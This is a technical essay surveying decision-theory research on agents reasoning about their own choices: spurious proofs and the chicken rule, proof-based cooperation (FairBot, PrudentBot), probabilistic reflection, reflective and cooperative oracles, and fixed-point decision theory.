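Using probabilities does not solve the problem. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1,000 for output 1 and 5 for output 2, and an M that gives probability 99% to "output 1 earns 1" and to "output 2 earns 5". The agent returns 2, which makes both statements true, the first only because the agent does not output 1. A test that penalises M only for believing falsehoods would therefore miss the fault. In McAllister's terms, a version of this M that is certain of both statements meets the accuracy condition but fails counterfactual accuracy. *Embedded Agency* adds that an agent with 95% confidence that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason wrongly about the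 case to which it gives 95%. The later Troll Bridge problem can mislead agents that use probabilities in a related way.

### Acting against any proof of one's own choice

The spurious proof succeeds because the agent lets a proof that it will not take the 10 stop it from taking the 10. Nesov's remedy is for the agent to do whatever it has proved it will not do. Slepnev and Nesov used this rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program halts. A program that searches for a proof halts only if there is one, so the oracle can tell the agent whether a statement has a proof of any length. The agent proceeds in three steps:

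1. If the system proves that the agent does not return some output a, return a at once.
2. For every output a, find a u such that the system proves "if the agent returns a, the world returns u". If some output has no such u, give up.
3. Return the output with the greatest u.

The first step is known as "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. In the five-and-ten problem, Peano arithmetic proves from the world's code that taking the 10 yields $10. If it also proved that taking the 10 yields nothing, it would prove that the agent does not take the 10. The agent would then take it, by the first step, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, there is no spurious proof, and the agent takes the 10. The argument from Löb's theorem fails because a proof of P would no longer lead the agent to take the 5.

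The repair works only if the agent cannot derive its own choice. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent takes the 10, it would also prove that the agent does not take the 5, and the chicken rule would make the agent take the 5. An observer who assumes that Peano arithmetic proves only truths can work out in a few lines that the agent takes the 10, but the agent cannot, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that assumption about itself.

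The oracle keeps Peano arithmetic from proving what the agent will choose. When an ordinary program halts, its output can always be proved, because the record of its run is a proof. With an oracle, the agent's choice depends on certain proofs not existing, and Peano arithmetic cannot in general prove that a proof does not exist.

The chicken rule resembles the weak thesis of Spohn and Levi, that a deliberating agent gives none of its options probability 0 or 1. They defended the thesis as a claim about rational deliberation, whereas the chicken rule builds it into the agent. In *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory*, swordsintoploughshares (2018) similarly argues that an agent's logical uncertainty about its own decision protects it, and calls it absurd to know what one will choose before choosing. But the chicken rule does not require graded credence, since an agent with no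 credence about its choice satisfies the rule.

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) gives a version for agents without an oracle. Such an agent's choice is provable, so the agent must act before it finds a proof. Suppose the natural proofs of what each output earns have length at most L. A spurious proof of the same length would combine with a natural one to give a proof, little more than 2L long, that the agent does not choose some output. If the agent applies the chicken rule to all proofs up to that length, it cannot find a spurious proof before the natural ones.

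The designer has to know L in advance. A commenter also pointed out that the length of the protected search is part of the agent's code, so increasing it might lengthen proofs about the agent and therefore increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen, although it doesn't in Newcomb's problem, where the natural proofs don't involve the agent's internals.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a design in which the order of the search replaces a separate chicken rule. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the agent looks for a proof that one of its policies implies that outcome, and it returns the first policy for which it finds one. If the system refuted one of the agent's policies, that policy would imply the best outcome on the list, and the search would stop there. The paper credits Benson-Tilsen (2014) with showing that such an agent reliably selects the best policy for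 which it can prove an outcome.

Knowing too much about another agent can also be a handicap. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has much less computing power than the agent, the agent can simulate the predictor and derive what is in the closed box. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds, so the agent takes both, and a predictor that expects this leaves the closed box empty.

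Nesov suggested that the agent could also act against early proofs that the predictor expects it to take one box. Until it had decided, the agent could then derive the prediction only by assuming that it takes one box. He left open whether this works. Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable. Nesov tentatively answered that it might treat every fact this way, since controlling an event may mean being able to predict it only by assuming one's own choice.

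### Cooperation by mutual proof

Agents that act only on proof are most successful in the prisoner's dilemma, where McAllister's conditions permit only mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play the game once after reading each other's code. Earlier writers had found a program, here called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that such cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one program's code ends it.

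FairBot is like DupocBot without the length limit. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate. Let a be "the first FairBot cooperates" and b be "the second FairBot cooperates". If a has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so b is true. Similarly, if b has a proof, a is true. A proof of "a and b" would contain a proof of each, so it would make "a and b" true. By Löb's theorem, "a and b" has a proof, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

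Two FairBots can cooperate even if their programs are written in different languages or use proof systems that contradict each other, as long as those systems have enough in common. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only truths.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and a stronger system proves that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The stronger system is Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs it because FairBot defects when no proof of cooperation exists, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists without assuming its own consistency.

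| Program | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | defects | defects | defects | defects | cooperates |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

These results show how certainty about another program's choice can rest on a derivation, as Nesov demanded. They also show how requiring proof can leave only one of two self-consistent answers. Two programs that each cooperate exactly when the other does could consistently both cooperate or both defect, but if each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other does, both must cooperate. Barasz and colleagues attribute this to FairBot's positive criterion for action. By the same argument, a program that defected only when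 it could prove that its opponent defected would defect against itself. The answer the programs derive therefore depends on what their designer has them try to prove.

A bounded form of Löb's theorem gives the same result for versions with a limit on proof length, if the limit is large enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument to show that when two designers each submit FairBot, neither could gain by submitting a different program. Barasz and colleagues caution that real agents do not exchange source code with perfect reliability, and that the computations might be intractably long. No program is best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code.

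Proof helps an agent less when it has to divide a prize. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes Slepnev's game, in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The human writes 9, reasoning that a powerful predictor will foresee this choice. The agent proves that the human has written 9, so its best reply is 1.

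### The numbered copies as proof searchers

Barasz and colleagues listed coordination games as an open problem. Programs like FairBot can turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems, but the paper's results do not help resolve those problems. Barasz and colleagues did not apply their theorems to Dai's numbered-copies game, so the derivation that follows is not theirs.

Suppose, for example, that each run returns A if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the other returns B, and otherwise returns B. If the run with input 1 had such a proof, the run with input 2 would have a mirror-image proof, because its definition is the same with the runs exchanged. Both would then return A, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. Therefore neither proof exists, and both runs return B and earn nothing.

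The same thing happens with any rule based on proof if the two runs have mirror-image definitions. Let p be "S returns A on input 1" and q be "S returns A on input 2". Each run chooses by checking which statements have proofs, so p is equivalent to some formula φ(p, q) in which p and q appear only inside claims about what is provable. Exchanging the runs gives q's definition, φ(q, p). The argument then has three steps:

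1. Barasz and colleagues use a theorem of provability logic, the logic of such claims, that any equation of this kind has a solution, and another that all its solutions are provably equivalent. Solving the first equation for p gives p ↔ h(q), for some formula h. Since q satisfies the same equation with p and q exchanged, q ↔ h(p).
2. Substituting each result into the other gives p ↔ h(h(p)) and q ↔ h(h(q)).
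3. So p and q are solutions of a single equation, x ↔ h(h(x)). By the second theorem, Peano arithmetic proves p ↔ q.

The two runs therefore return the same letter and earn nothing. With an oracle, S can prove this too. It finds that A and B each earn 0, breaks the tie alphabetically, and returns A on both inputs. UDT1 with even credences also returns A twice and gets 0, but it expects 10. The proof searcher correctly expects 0 but still loses, like the M that forecast "same letter" for both runs and failed only counterfactual accuracy.

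This supports Dai's suspicion that symmetry would make the runs fail. Nesov had replied that the inputs 1 and 2 are different, but with unlimited proofs this makes no difference, because the theorems depend only on the form of the definitions. His appeal to limited resources avoids this problem. A statement about input 2 may be slightly longer than the same statement about input 1, so one run might find a proof within the length limit while the matching proof for the other run is slightly too long. If either run acts on a sound proof that its output earns 20, the two runs earn 20, but nothing ensures that either finds such a proof. Barasz and colleagues also say that their theorems hold for bounded programs with the right parameters, so a high limit would probably restore the symmetry.

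Deliberately unequal search limits are more reliable. Suppose the code allows only a short search on input 2 but, on input 1, a search long enough to reproduce the whole of the other run. The run with input 1 can then derive the letter that the other run returns, prove that the opposite letter earns 20, and return it. The same code also wins the version that pays for matching letters, whereas no fixed choice of letter for each input can win both versions. However, the search on input 1 must be far longer, and the designer must still decide which run will follow the other.

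The proof-based design in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* does not need unequal limits, because it compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs, as UDT1.1 does. In Dai's game, it would prove that "A on input 1, B on input 2" earns 20, and both runs would find that theorem first if they searched in the same order.

If the runs choose single letters and find no relevant proof, the result depends on their default. FairBot defects by default, the five-and-ten agent takes the 10, the design in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* returns the first policy on its list, and the oracle version gives up. Two numbered copies with the same default letter earn nothing. A commenter suggested that the oracle version should treat an output with no proved value as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was uncomfortable calling it optimal, because missing proofs often arise in games between dissimilar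 players.

The bet on the quadrillionth digit of pi shows how an agent without credences can forgo a large expected gain. In one second, Slepnev's agent can prove that declining earns $1, but it cannot prove what betting earns, so it declines. It would still decline if the prize were $30,000, even though a credence of 1/10 in each digit would give the bet an expected value of $8,993.

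## Credences that help to make themselves true, 2013 to 2026

Graded credences would let a proof-based agent accept good bets on digits of pi, but some facts depend on the credences themselves, such as the output of a program that reads a reasoner's credence or the letters that the two runs return in Dai's game. In 2013 four researchers addressed such facts with a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

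### A logic that describes its own probabilities

The logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a predicate that applies to exactly its own true sentences. With such a predicate, the language could form the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. The 2013 paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* replaces truth with probability. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász wrote it, according to *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop with the other three.

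The paper starts with a theory, such as standard set theory, and a coherent credence function P that gives the theory's axioms probability 1. It then adds a symbol, written Prob here, so that sentences can mention the probabilities that P assigns. At this stage, Prob need not describe P correctly. P could assign probability 1 to a sentence φ and also to the sentence stating that Prob(φ) is not 1.

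An obvious remedy is to require, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, that

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

No coherent function meets this requirement. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why, using a sentence G that is equivalent to "Prob(G) is below 1". By the requirement, P(G) is below 1 if and only if P assigns probability 1 to "Prob(G) is below 1". Since G is equivalent to that sentence, P(G) would be below 1 if and only if it equaled 1, which is impossible.

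The paper's reflection principle keeps only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(φ) < b) = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.3, P must assign probability 1 to the statement that Prob(φ) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, to the statement that it lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and so on. P does not have to assign probability 1 to the statement that Prob(φ) is exactly 0.3.

This small gap is enough to avoid the paradox. Let L be the sentence "Prob(L) is below one half". P(L) cannot be below one half, because P would then be certain of that, and so certain of L, which would make P(L) equal to 1. P(L) cannot be above one half either, because P would then be certain that L is false, which would make P(L) equal to 0. If P(L) is exactly one half, P is certain only that Prob(L) is extremely close to one half, so it can give probability one half to Prob(L) being slightly below one half, and therefore to L.

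Now let H be the sentence "Prob(H) is above one half". The same reasoning gives a different result, because a credence in H above one half makes H true.

| Supposed credence | What the principle requires for L | What the principle requires for H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, a contradiction | 0, stable |
| Between 0 and ½ | 1, a contradiction | 0, a contradiction |
| Exactly ½ | no conflict, stable | no conflict, stable |
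| Between ½ and 1 | 0, a contradiction | 1, a contradiction |
| 1 | 0, a contradiction | 1, stable |

So no P that obeys the principle can be certain that L is true or certain that it is false. More computing time would not change this, because a coherent P is already certain of every theorem. The philosophers who defended graded credence in mathematics had appealed to the limits of real reasoners, but the argument from L does not depend on those limits.

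However, a stable credence in these sentences is not always accurate. An observer who knows that P(L) is exactly one half can see that L is false, since one half is not below one half. The agent whose credences are P cannot draw this conclusion because it does not know the exact value of P(L). H is false if P(H) is 0 or one half, and true if P(H) is 1. Only credences of 0 and 1 are therefore accurate for H, but the principle does not favour either of them.

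*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to analyse sentences like H with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The ordinary theorem shows that the corresponding sentence about proof, "this sentence has a proof", does have a proof. But the reflection principle leaves all three values of P(H) open.

To show that some P obeys the principle, the paper uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof has three steps:

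1. Take the set of all coherent functions that give the theory probability 1.
2. For each function in the set, list the correct statements of the form "Prob(φ) is between a and b" that describe it. Then find all the functions that are certain of everything on that list.
3. Kakutani's theorem implies that at least one function is among those found for its own list. That function is certain of the correct statements about itself, so it obeys the principle.

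The proof does not give a way to compute such a function. P also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the reflection principle, because a contradiction would follow.

### Credence in facts that an agent controls

L and H are artificial sentences, but an agent's own decisions raise a similar difficulty. In a LessWrong discussion of logical probability, one participant suggested that representing any uncertainty by probabilities might be a mistake. An agent's decision-making controls some logical facts, including what its own code returns, so a correct definition of probability would have to depend on what the agent was going to do with the probabilities. The participant thought that some other concept should replace probability but did not know which one.

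The participant's first example was the absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle in decision theory. The driver will pass two identical exits and will not remember at the second whether he has passed the first. Suppose leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and passing both pays 1. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p², which is greatest when p is 2/3. He always reaches the first exit but reaches the second only with probability p. If he weights the exits by how often he reaches them, his credence that he is at the first should be 1/(1 + p), or 3/5 when p is 2/3. A driver who always left at the first exit would have credence 1. His credence about where he is therefore depends on his strategy, even though he is supposed to use that credence to choose the strategy.

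Another participant replied that the probabilities should attach to outcomes given a whole strategy. Savage's theory of expected utility assigns probabilities to whatever determines the outcome. The driver's strategy for both exits determines his payoff, but his action at one exit does not. He can therefore choose p from the formula above without using any credence about where he is, though he may still have one.

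The first participant was not convinced, because an action in Savage's theory is a function that gives a consequence for every state of the world. The strategy "always leave" gives no consequence for the state "I am at the second exit", because a driver who follows it never gets there. The reply was that the state should describe only the starting position and the rules. The first participant then pointed out that a randomised strategy still does not give one definite consequence. If the theory treats the randomising device as part of the world, the theorem may give that device probabilities other than the intended ones, and if the designer specifies the probabilities by hand, the theorem contributes little.

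This last objection concerns the foundations of Savage's theory and does not affect the driver's calculation. The proposed change works for Dai's game, where UDT1.1 already assigns probabilities to histories given a whole mapping. The digit of pi needs no change, because no strategy influences it. Neither repair covers another player with different code, because the agent's strategy may not determine that player's choice. If that player is also predicting the agent, each needs a credence that takes the other's into account.

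### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applied the fixed-point idea to programs that predict one another. Two such programs cannot predict each other by simulation, because neither simulation would finish. A halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict another program that uses a halting oracle.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which returns either 0 or 1, and a rational number p. It asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle follows these rules:

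- If the probability is greater than p, it answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer and may choose at random.

The borderline rule prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself returns 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns the opposite of the oracle's output. If the program returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always output 1 and the program would always return 0. If it returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always output 0 and the program would always return 1. The oracle's output must therefore be random, and the program must return 1 exactly half the time.

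A program that returns the oracle's answer unchanged behaves like the sentence H. It may always return 1, never return 1, or return 1 half the time, depending on the oracle. But these programs randomise, so a credence of one half in what they return can be accurate as well as stable. By contrast, the credence of one half in L was stable only because P was slightly uncertain about its own value.

An agent with a reflective oracle can estimate the probability that another program returns 1 by making a series of queries that each halve the remaining range. Ten queries narrow it to an interval about 0.001 wide. Checking whether the quadrillionth digit of pi is 7 takes only one. A program that computes the digit and returns 1 if it is 7 does so with probability 1 or 0, so the agent only needs to ask whether that probability is above one half. The agent therefore has no use for a credence of 1/10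 in each possible digit. It may still need graded credences, but only about the outputs of programs that the oracle's random answers affect.

Fallenstein and colleagues also use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists. They consider every assignment of probabilities to programs and to the oracle's answers, and a rule that revises each assignment to fit the conditions above. If the oracle's answer jumped straight from 0 to 1, there might be no assignment that the rule leaves unchanged. The borderline case prevents this by allowing any probability from 0 to 1 at the point where the answer changes.

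Fallenstein and colleagues also show how to build a reflective oracle from a game for some finite sets of queries. Suppose that there are n queries and that the programs in them consult the oracle only about one another, at most B times each. The game then has n(2B + 1) players, each with two options. Every equilibrium gives the answers of a reflective oracle, so any method of finding equilibria can find such an oracle. The program that returns the opposite of the oracle's answer needs only three players. The first represents the oracle's answer, the second has to randomise in the same way as the first so that the program can sample the answer independently, and the third enforces this by playing a form of matching pennies.

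### How equilibria follow

The oracle can also choose an agent's actions. Suppose the agent has two options, 0 and 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. It considers each option by running the world program with its own output replaced by that option, while every other agent's program stays as it is. Let u(0) and u(1) be the resulting utilities. The agent then defines an auxiliary program that returns 1 with probability

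[u(1) − u(0) + 1] / 2.

The auxiliary program's overall probability of returning 1 is above one half exactly when option 1 has the greater expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half and returns the oracle's answer. In one of their examples, option 0 pays $20 and option 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75. The auxiliary program then returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375, so the oracle has to answer 0 and the agent takes the $20.

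When several agents choose this way, each makes a best reply to what the others actually do. If an agent has two equally good options, the oracle may randomise between them. The agents therefore play a Nash equilibrium, possibly one in which they randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

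Their method also applies to Dai's numbered copies, which they did not discuss. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let option 1 stand for the letter A. Let x be the probability that the run with input 1 returns A, and y the probability that the run with input 2 does. For the run with input 1, A is worth 1 − y and B is worth y, so its auxiliary program returns 1 with probability (1 − y − y + 1) / 2 = 1 − y. The run therefore returns A if y is below one half and B if y is above one half. The other run does the same with x. Only three pairs (x, y) meet both conditions.

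| Oracle | Run with input 1 | Run with input 2 | Average utility in Dai's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A,B" | always A | always B | 20 |
| "B,A" | always B | always A | 20 |
| "Even" | A half the time | A half the time | 10 |

With the "A,B" oracle, each run makes one query and wins without having derived the other run's output from the rules of the game. The two inputs lead to different queries, and the oracle may answer them differently even though they are mirror images of each other. Runs that search for proofs without a length limit cannot do this.

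Nesov had complained that nobody could infer history F from the game. With reflective oracles, the same complaint applies to the choice of oracle, because nothing in the definition favours "A,B" over "B,A". An oracle that had to treat mirror-image queries alike would make x equal to y, and only the "Even" oracle does that. The runs would then do no better than two people tossing coins. The runs also have to share one oracle. If the run with input 1 consulted the "A,B" oracle and the run with input 2 consulted the "B,A" oracle, both would return A and earn nothing. The shared oracle has the same role as McAllister's builder, who selected one M for both runs.

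Equal credences were not a fixed point when both runs broke ties alphabetically. The "Even" oracle breaks each tie with a fresh random answer, so a credence of one half is correct. The players in matching pennies need random tie-breaking to reach an equilibrium.

### Choosing a better oracle

A reflective oracle can also lead agents to a poor outcome. In the game with the $100 and $200 buttons, one oracle makes both players press button 1, and another makes both press button 2. With a third oracle, each player presses button 1 with probability 2/3 and wins about $67 on average. All three satisfy the definition of a reflective oracle. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that choose by the method above always defect. *Reflective oracles and superationality* examines whether agents with reflective oracles could do better than Nash equilibria.

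In *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), Scott Garrabrant proposed choosing among reflective oracles by their results, an idea developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each program has a utility function, which its author might write as a comment in the source code. The aim is to find a reflective oracle that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other would make some program better off without making another worse off.

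The example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that use the oracle to match each other, so that both cooperate with the same probability. Every probability from 0 to 1 is self-consistent. With Dai's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each program gets 1 + 3p − p² on average if both cooperate with probability p. This rises from 1 when p is 0 to 3 when p is 1, so a cooperative oracle makes both cooperate. FairBot reached the same result because its designer had it search for a proof of cooperation, whereas the matching programs cooperate because of the rule for choosing an oracle.

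Ordinary Pareto optimality would exclude nothing, because for every program with some utility function there is another with the opposite one, so whatever helps the first harms the second. A cooperative oracle therefore considers only the programs involved in a given computation. If a third program would get higher utility from the two players defecting, but neither player's code calls it, the oracle ignores that program's utility. *Cooperative Oracles* describes this test as clunky because it checks for calls in the code, not whether one result depends on another. The oracle's answers must also be accurate, so it can choose only among self-consistent results and cannot make a program depart from its code.

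In Dai's game, this rule would exclude the "Even" oracle but would not choose between the other two, which are equally good. Any further tie-breaker would work, as long as both runs used the resulting oracle. The rule also selects the $200 outcome in the button game. It does not help agents who make best replies in the prisoner's dilemma, because they have only one equilibrium. In the game where one agent gets 5 and the other gets 4, both ways of dividing the prize are Pareto optimal. Garrabrant and his colleagues wanted each player to specify what it would consider fair, but left open how it should decide that.

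Garrabrant later stopped the series of posts because a co-author was preparing a formal paper. When a reader who could not find the paper asked about it, he replied that he did not intend to return to the subject. *Distributed Cooperation* formalises a procedure, already known at MIRI, for reaching the kind of Pareto-optimal equilibrium that a cooperative oracle would select. It also extends the procedure from two players with two moves each to any finite number of players and moves.

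### Learning what other players will do

Agents in repeated games might not need an oracle that tells them what the others will do, because they could start with graded credences and learn. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that this works in an infinitely repeated game if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow, a condition economists call a grain of truth. If every player also maximises expected utility, their play approaches an equilibrium in which no one could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone.

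The condition is hard to meet because the other players are reasoning in the same way. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the other to defect soon does best to defect just before that. This best reply is one of the strategies considered, so the players' credences about each other can be right. If they also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies considered, and a Bayesian player has to follow a strategy that its opponent had ruled out.

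A list of all computable strategies has the same defect, because the best reply to a mixture of them is usually not computable. Leike and colleagues instead list every strategy that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. Some of these programs may never return an output, so the probabilities of their outputs can add up to less than 1, and the oracle assigns the missing probability. A program with the oracle can then compute a weighted mixture of all the strategies, and another can compute a best reply to that mixture, so the best reply is also on the list.

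This result lets a player hold graded credences about opponents as capable as itself without ruling out what they will actually do. But graded credences are not enough if the player must also learn the rules of the game. A player that fears an action might cause a permanent loss may never try it, even if it is the best one. Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling to make the player explore enough. The player draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current credences, and for a while acts as if it were certain of that hypothesis. Players who all do this come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium in any computable game, even if none of them knew the rules at the start. The method combines graded probability with certainty, since the player keeps graded credences but acts on a temporary commitment to one hypothesis.

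Leike and colleagues also found an oracle that is limit computable, whereas the original proof established only that an oracle exists. Limit computable means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell how close a given guess is. At stage k, the program assigns each of the first k queries a probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and rejects any assignment that already breaks the oracle's rules. It then moves on to finer assignments consistent with the ones it has kept.

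Two numbered copies could both carry out this search. If they examined the assignments in the same order, they would approach the same oracle, so the order would serve as their tie-breaker. But limit computability doesn't guarantee that their guesses will have settled by any given time. A copy that stopped early might act on a guess it would later have abandoned, and copies that stopped at different stages might use different guesses.

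*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends these results. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth and colleagues prove that ordinary Bayesian players approach an equilibrium when they know the repeated game. They also extend the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number and show that it is still limit computable. Randomised play can emerge in their model, although Bayesian decision theory never requires a player to randomise.

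None of these theorems guarantees that the players reach a good equilibrium. In a repeated version of Dai's game, two copies might settle on different letters and earn 20 in every round. Or they might keep tossing coins, which is also an equilibrium, and average 10.

The same method applies to an agent's credences about itself. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent that gives some weight to every computable environment. In 2023 Catt and colleagues described Self-AIXI, which also has credences about which strategy it is following. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's only if those credences become accurate, so its own strategy must be among those it considers. That paper uses reflective oracles to meet this condition, as do Wyeth and colleagues. An agent can therefore predict its own later acts with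 graded credences, as Levi allowed, and still choose well.

### Letting the agent choose among self-consistent beliefs

FixDT (fixed-point decision theory) lets the agent choose a self-consistent credence for itself, whereas a reflective oracle comes from outside the agent. Abram Demski described FixDT in 2023 and attributed the ideas mainly to Garrabrant, Eisenstat and himself.

An ordinary agent begins with one probability distribution. A FixDT agent begins with a function b that takes any distribution p and gives the distribution that would be correct if the agent believed p. It then chooses p under two constraints:

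- The epistemic constraint requires b(p) = p, so that the belief is still right once the agent holds it.
- The instrumental constraint requires the agent to choose, among the beliefs that pass, the one with the greatest expected utility.

Wishful thinking is possible only where believing something would make it true. For a digit of pi, b does not depend on p, because believing that the digit is a 7 does not make it a 7. If b gives each digit probability 1/10, that is the only fixed point, and the agent cannot choose a more convenient belief. The bank run example has two fixed points, and an agent whose belief guides the depositors chooses to be certain that the bank will survive.

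FixDT requires b to be continuous, which ensures that at least one fixed point exists. Without continuity there may be none, as with an event that happens exactly when the agent's credence in it is below one half. Suppose instead that the event's probability is 1 up to a credence of 0.49 and falls linearly to 0 at a credence of 0.51. One half is then a fixed point, because at that credence the event has probability one half, as the sentence L did. Demski regards continuity as a limit on how exactly the agent knows itself.

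The theory can also treat actions as a kind of belief. If an engineer wires a robot's motor to turn on with whatever probability the robot assigns to its running, the robot can turn it on by becoming certain that it will run. The robot's prediction is then its decision, whereas Levi held that an agent cannot predict an act while deciding on it. *On decision-prediction fixed points* compares such beliefs to self-confidence, since people who believe they can improve may work harder and so improve, while doubt may keep others from improving.

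Suppose that in Dai's game each run returns A with whatever probability the shared program assigns, x for one run and y for the other. Every pair (x, y) is then a fixed point, and the average utility is 20[x(1 − y) + y(1 − x)], which reaches 20 only at (1, 0) and (0, 1). FixDT therefore chooses certainty, as McAllister wanted, but for a reason that does not depend on having inferred the outcome. The two pairs are equally good, so the program also needs a tie-breaker. If it selects one of them before reading its input, both runs use the same pair and win. This is very close to UDT1.1, except that the program selects a joint belief instead of a mapping.

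FixDT can also produce cooperation. If an agent believes that another agent's probability of cooperating follows its own, it can choose a belief under which both almost certainly cooperate. If it is right about the connection, the other agent will do the same.

However, the agent has to learn b from experience, and Demski was pessimistic about this, although he did not claim to have proved it impossible. One example is the robot whose motor turns on exactly as often as it expects. Every credence p is a fixed point, and the robot would like to choose 1. If it gives 90% weight to this correct hypothesis and 10% to a mistaken one, on which the motor turns on only half as often as the robot expects, the combined function is 0.9p + 0.1 × p/2 = 0.95p, which equals p only when p is 0. The robot must therefore be certain that the motor will stay off. The motor does stay off, as it would under either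 hypothesis, so the robot never gets evidence against the mistaken one.

Two players can fall into a related trap. If they doubt that their choices are connected, both may defect, and since neither ever cooperates, neither can find out whether the other would have cooperated too.

Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. A fixed point is attractive if nearby beliefs lead to outcomes even nearer to it, and repulsive if they lead to outcomes further away. An agent that starts near an attractive point will find its predictions increasingly confirmed, but the attractive points may be the bad ones. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them, so that about 5% more occur than it forecasts. If it forecasts 100, there are 105. If it then forecasts 105, there are about 110. Each honest correction takes it further from the good outcome.

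The network could reduce its forecasts by 10%, but readers might notice and add the 10% back, and the published numbers would no longer be its actual probabilities. An engineer might similarly build a motor that favours good outcomes whatever the robot expects, making those outcomes easier for the robot to learn. Demski objects that the motor would be making part of the decision. If the motor always took the best action given the robot's beliefs, the design would return to ordinary decision theory.

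Rewarding accuracy does not reliably lead a forecaster to a fixed point either. Suppose that when a forecaster announces probability p, the event happens with probability 0.9p + 0.05. The only fixed point is 0.5. A common penalty for inaccuracy is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster announces 0.5, the penalty is always 0.25. If the forecaster announces 1, the event happens 95% of the time and the average penalty is 0.05. The forecaster scores better by announcing 1 because this makes the event easier to predict, even though it overstates the probability by five percentage points.

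## Logical induction and credence about one's own choices, 2016 to 2026

A FixDT agent needs a source of credences before it can choose among self-consistent ones. UDT1 also needs one, because Dai left M unspecified. One possible source is a prior over sentences, a probability distribution that a reasoner holds before working anything out.

Benja Fallenstein built a model of UDT on such a prior. A logical world in this model is any assignment of true or false to every sentence of arithmetic up to some enormous length. The prior excludes worlds that are inconsistent with a long but finite list of theorems and gives the rest equal weight. Like UDT1.1, the agent compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs, ranking each by its expected utility given that the agent implements it. If the agent assigned probability 0 to implementing some mapping, it would implement that mapping at once, which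 is a probabilistic form of the chicken rule.

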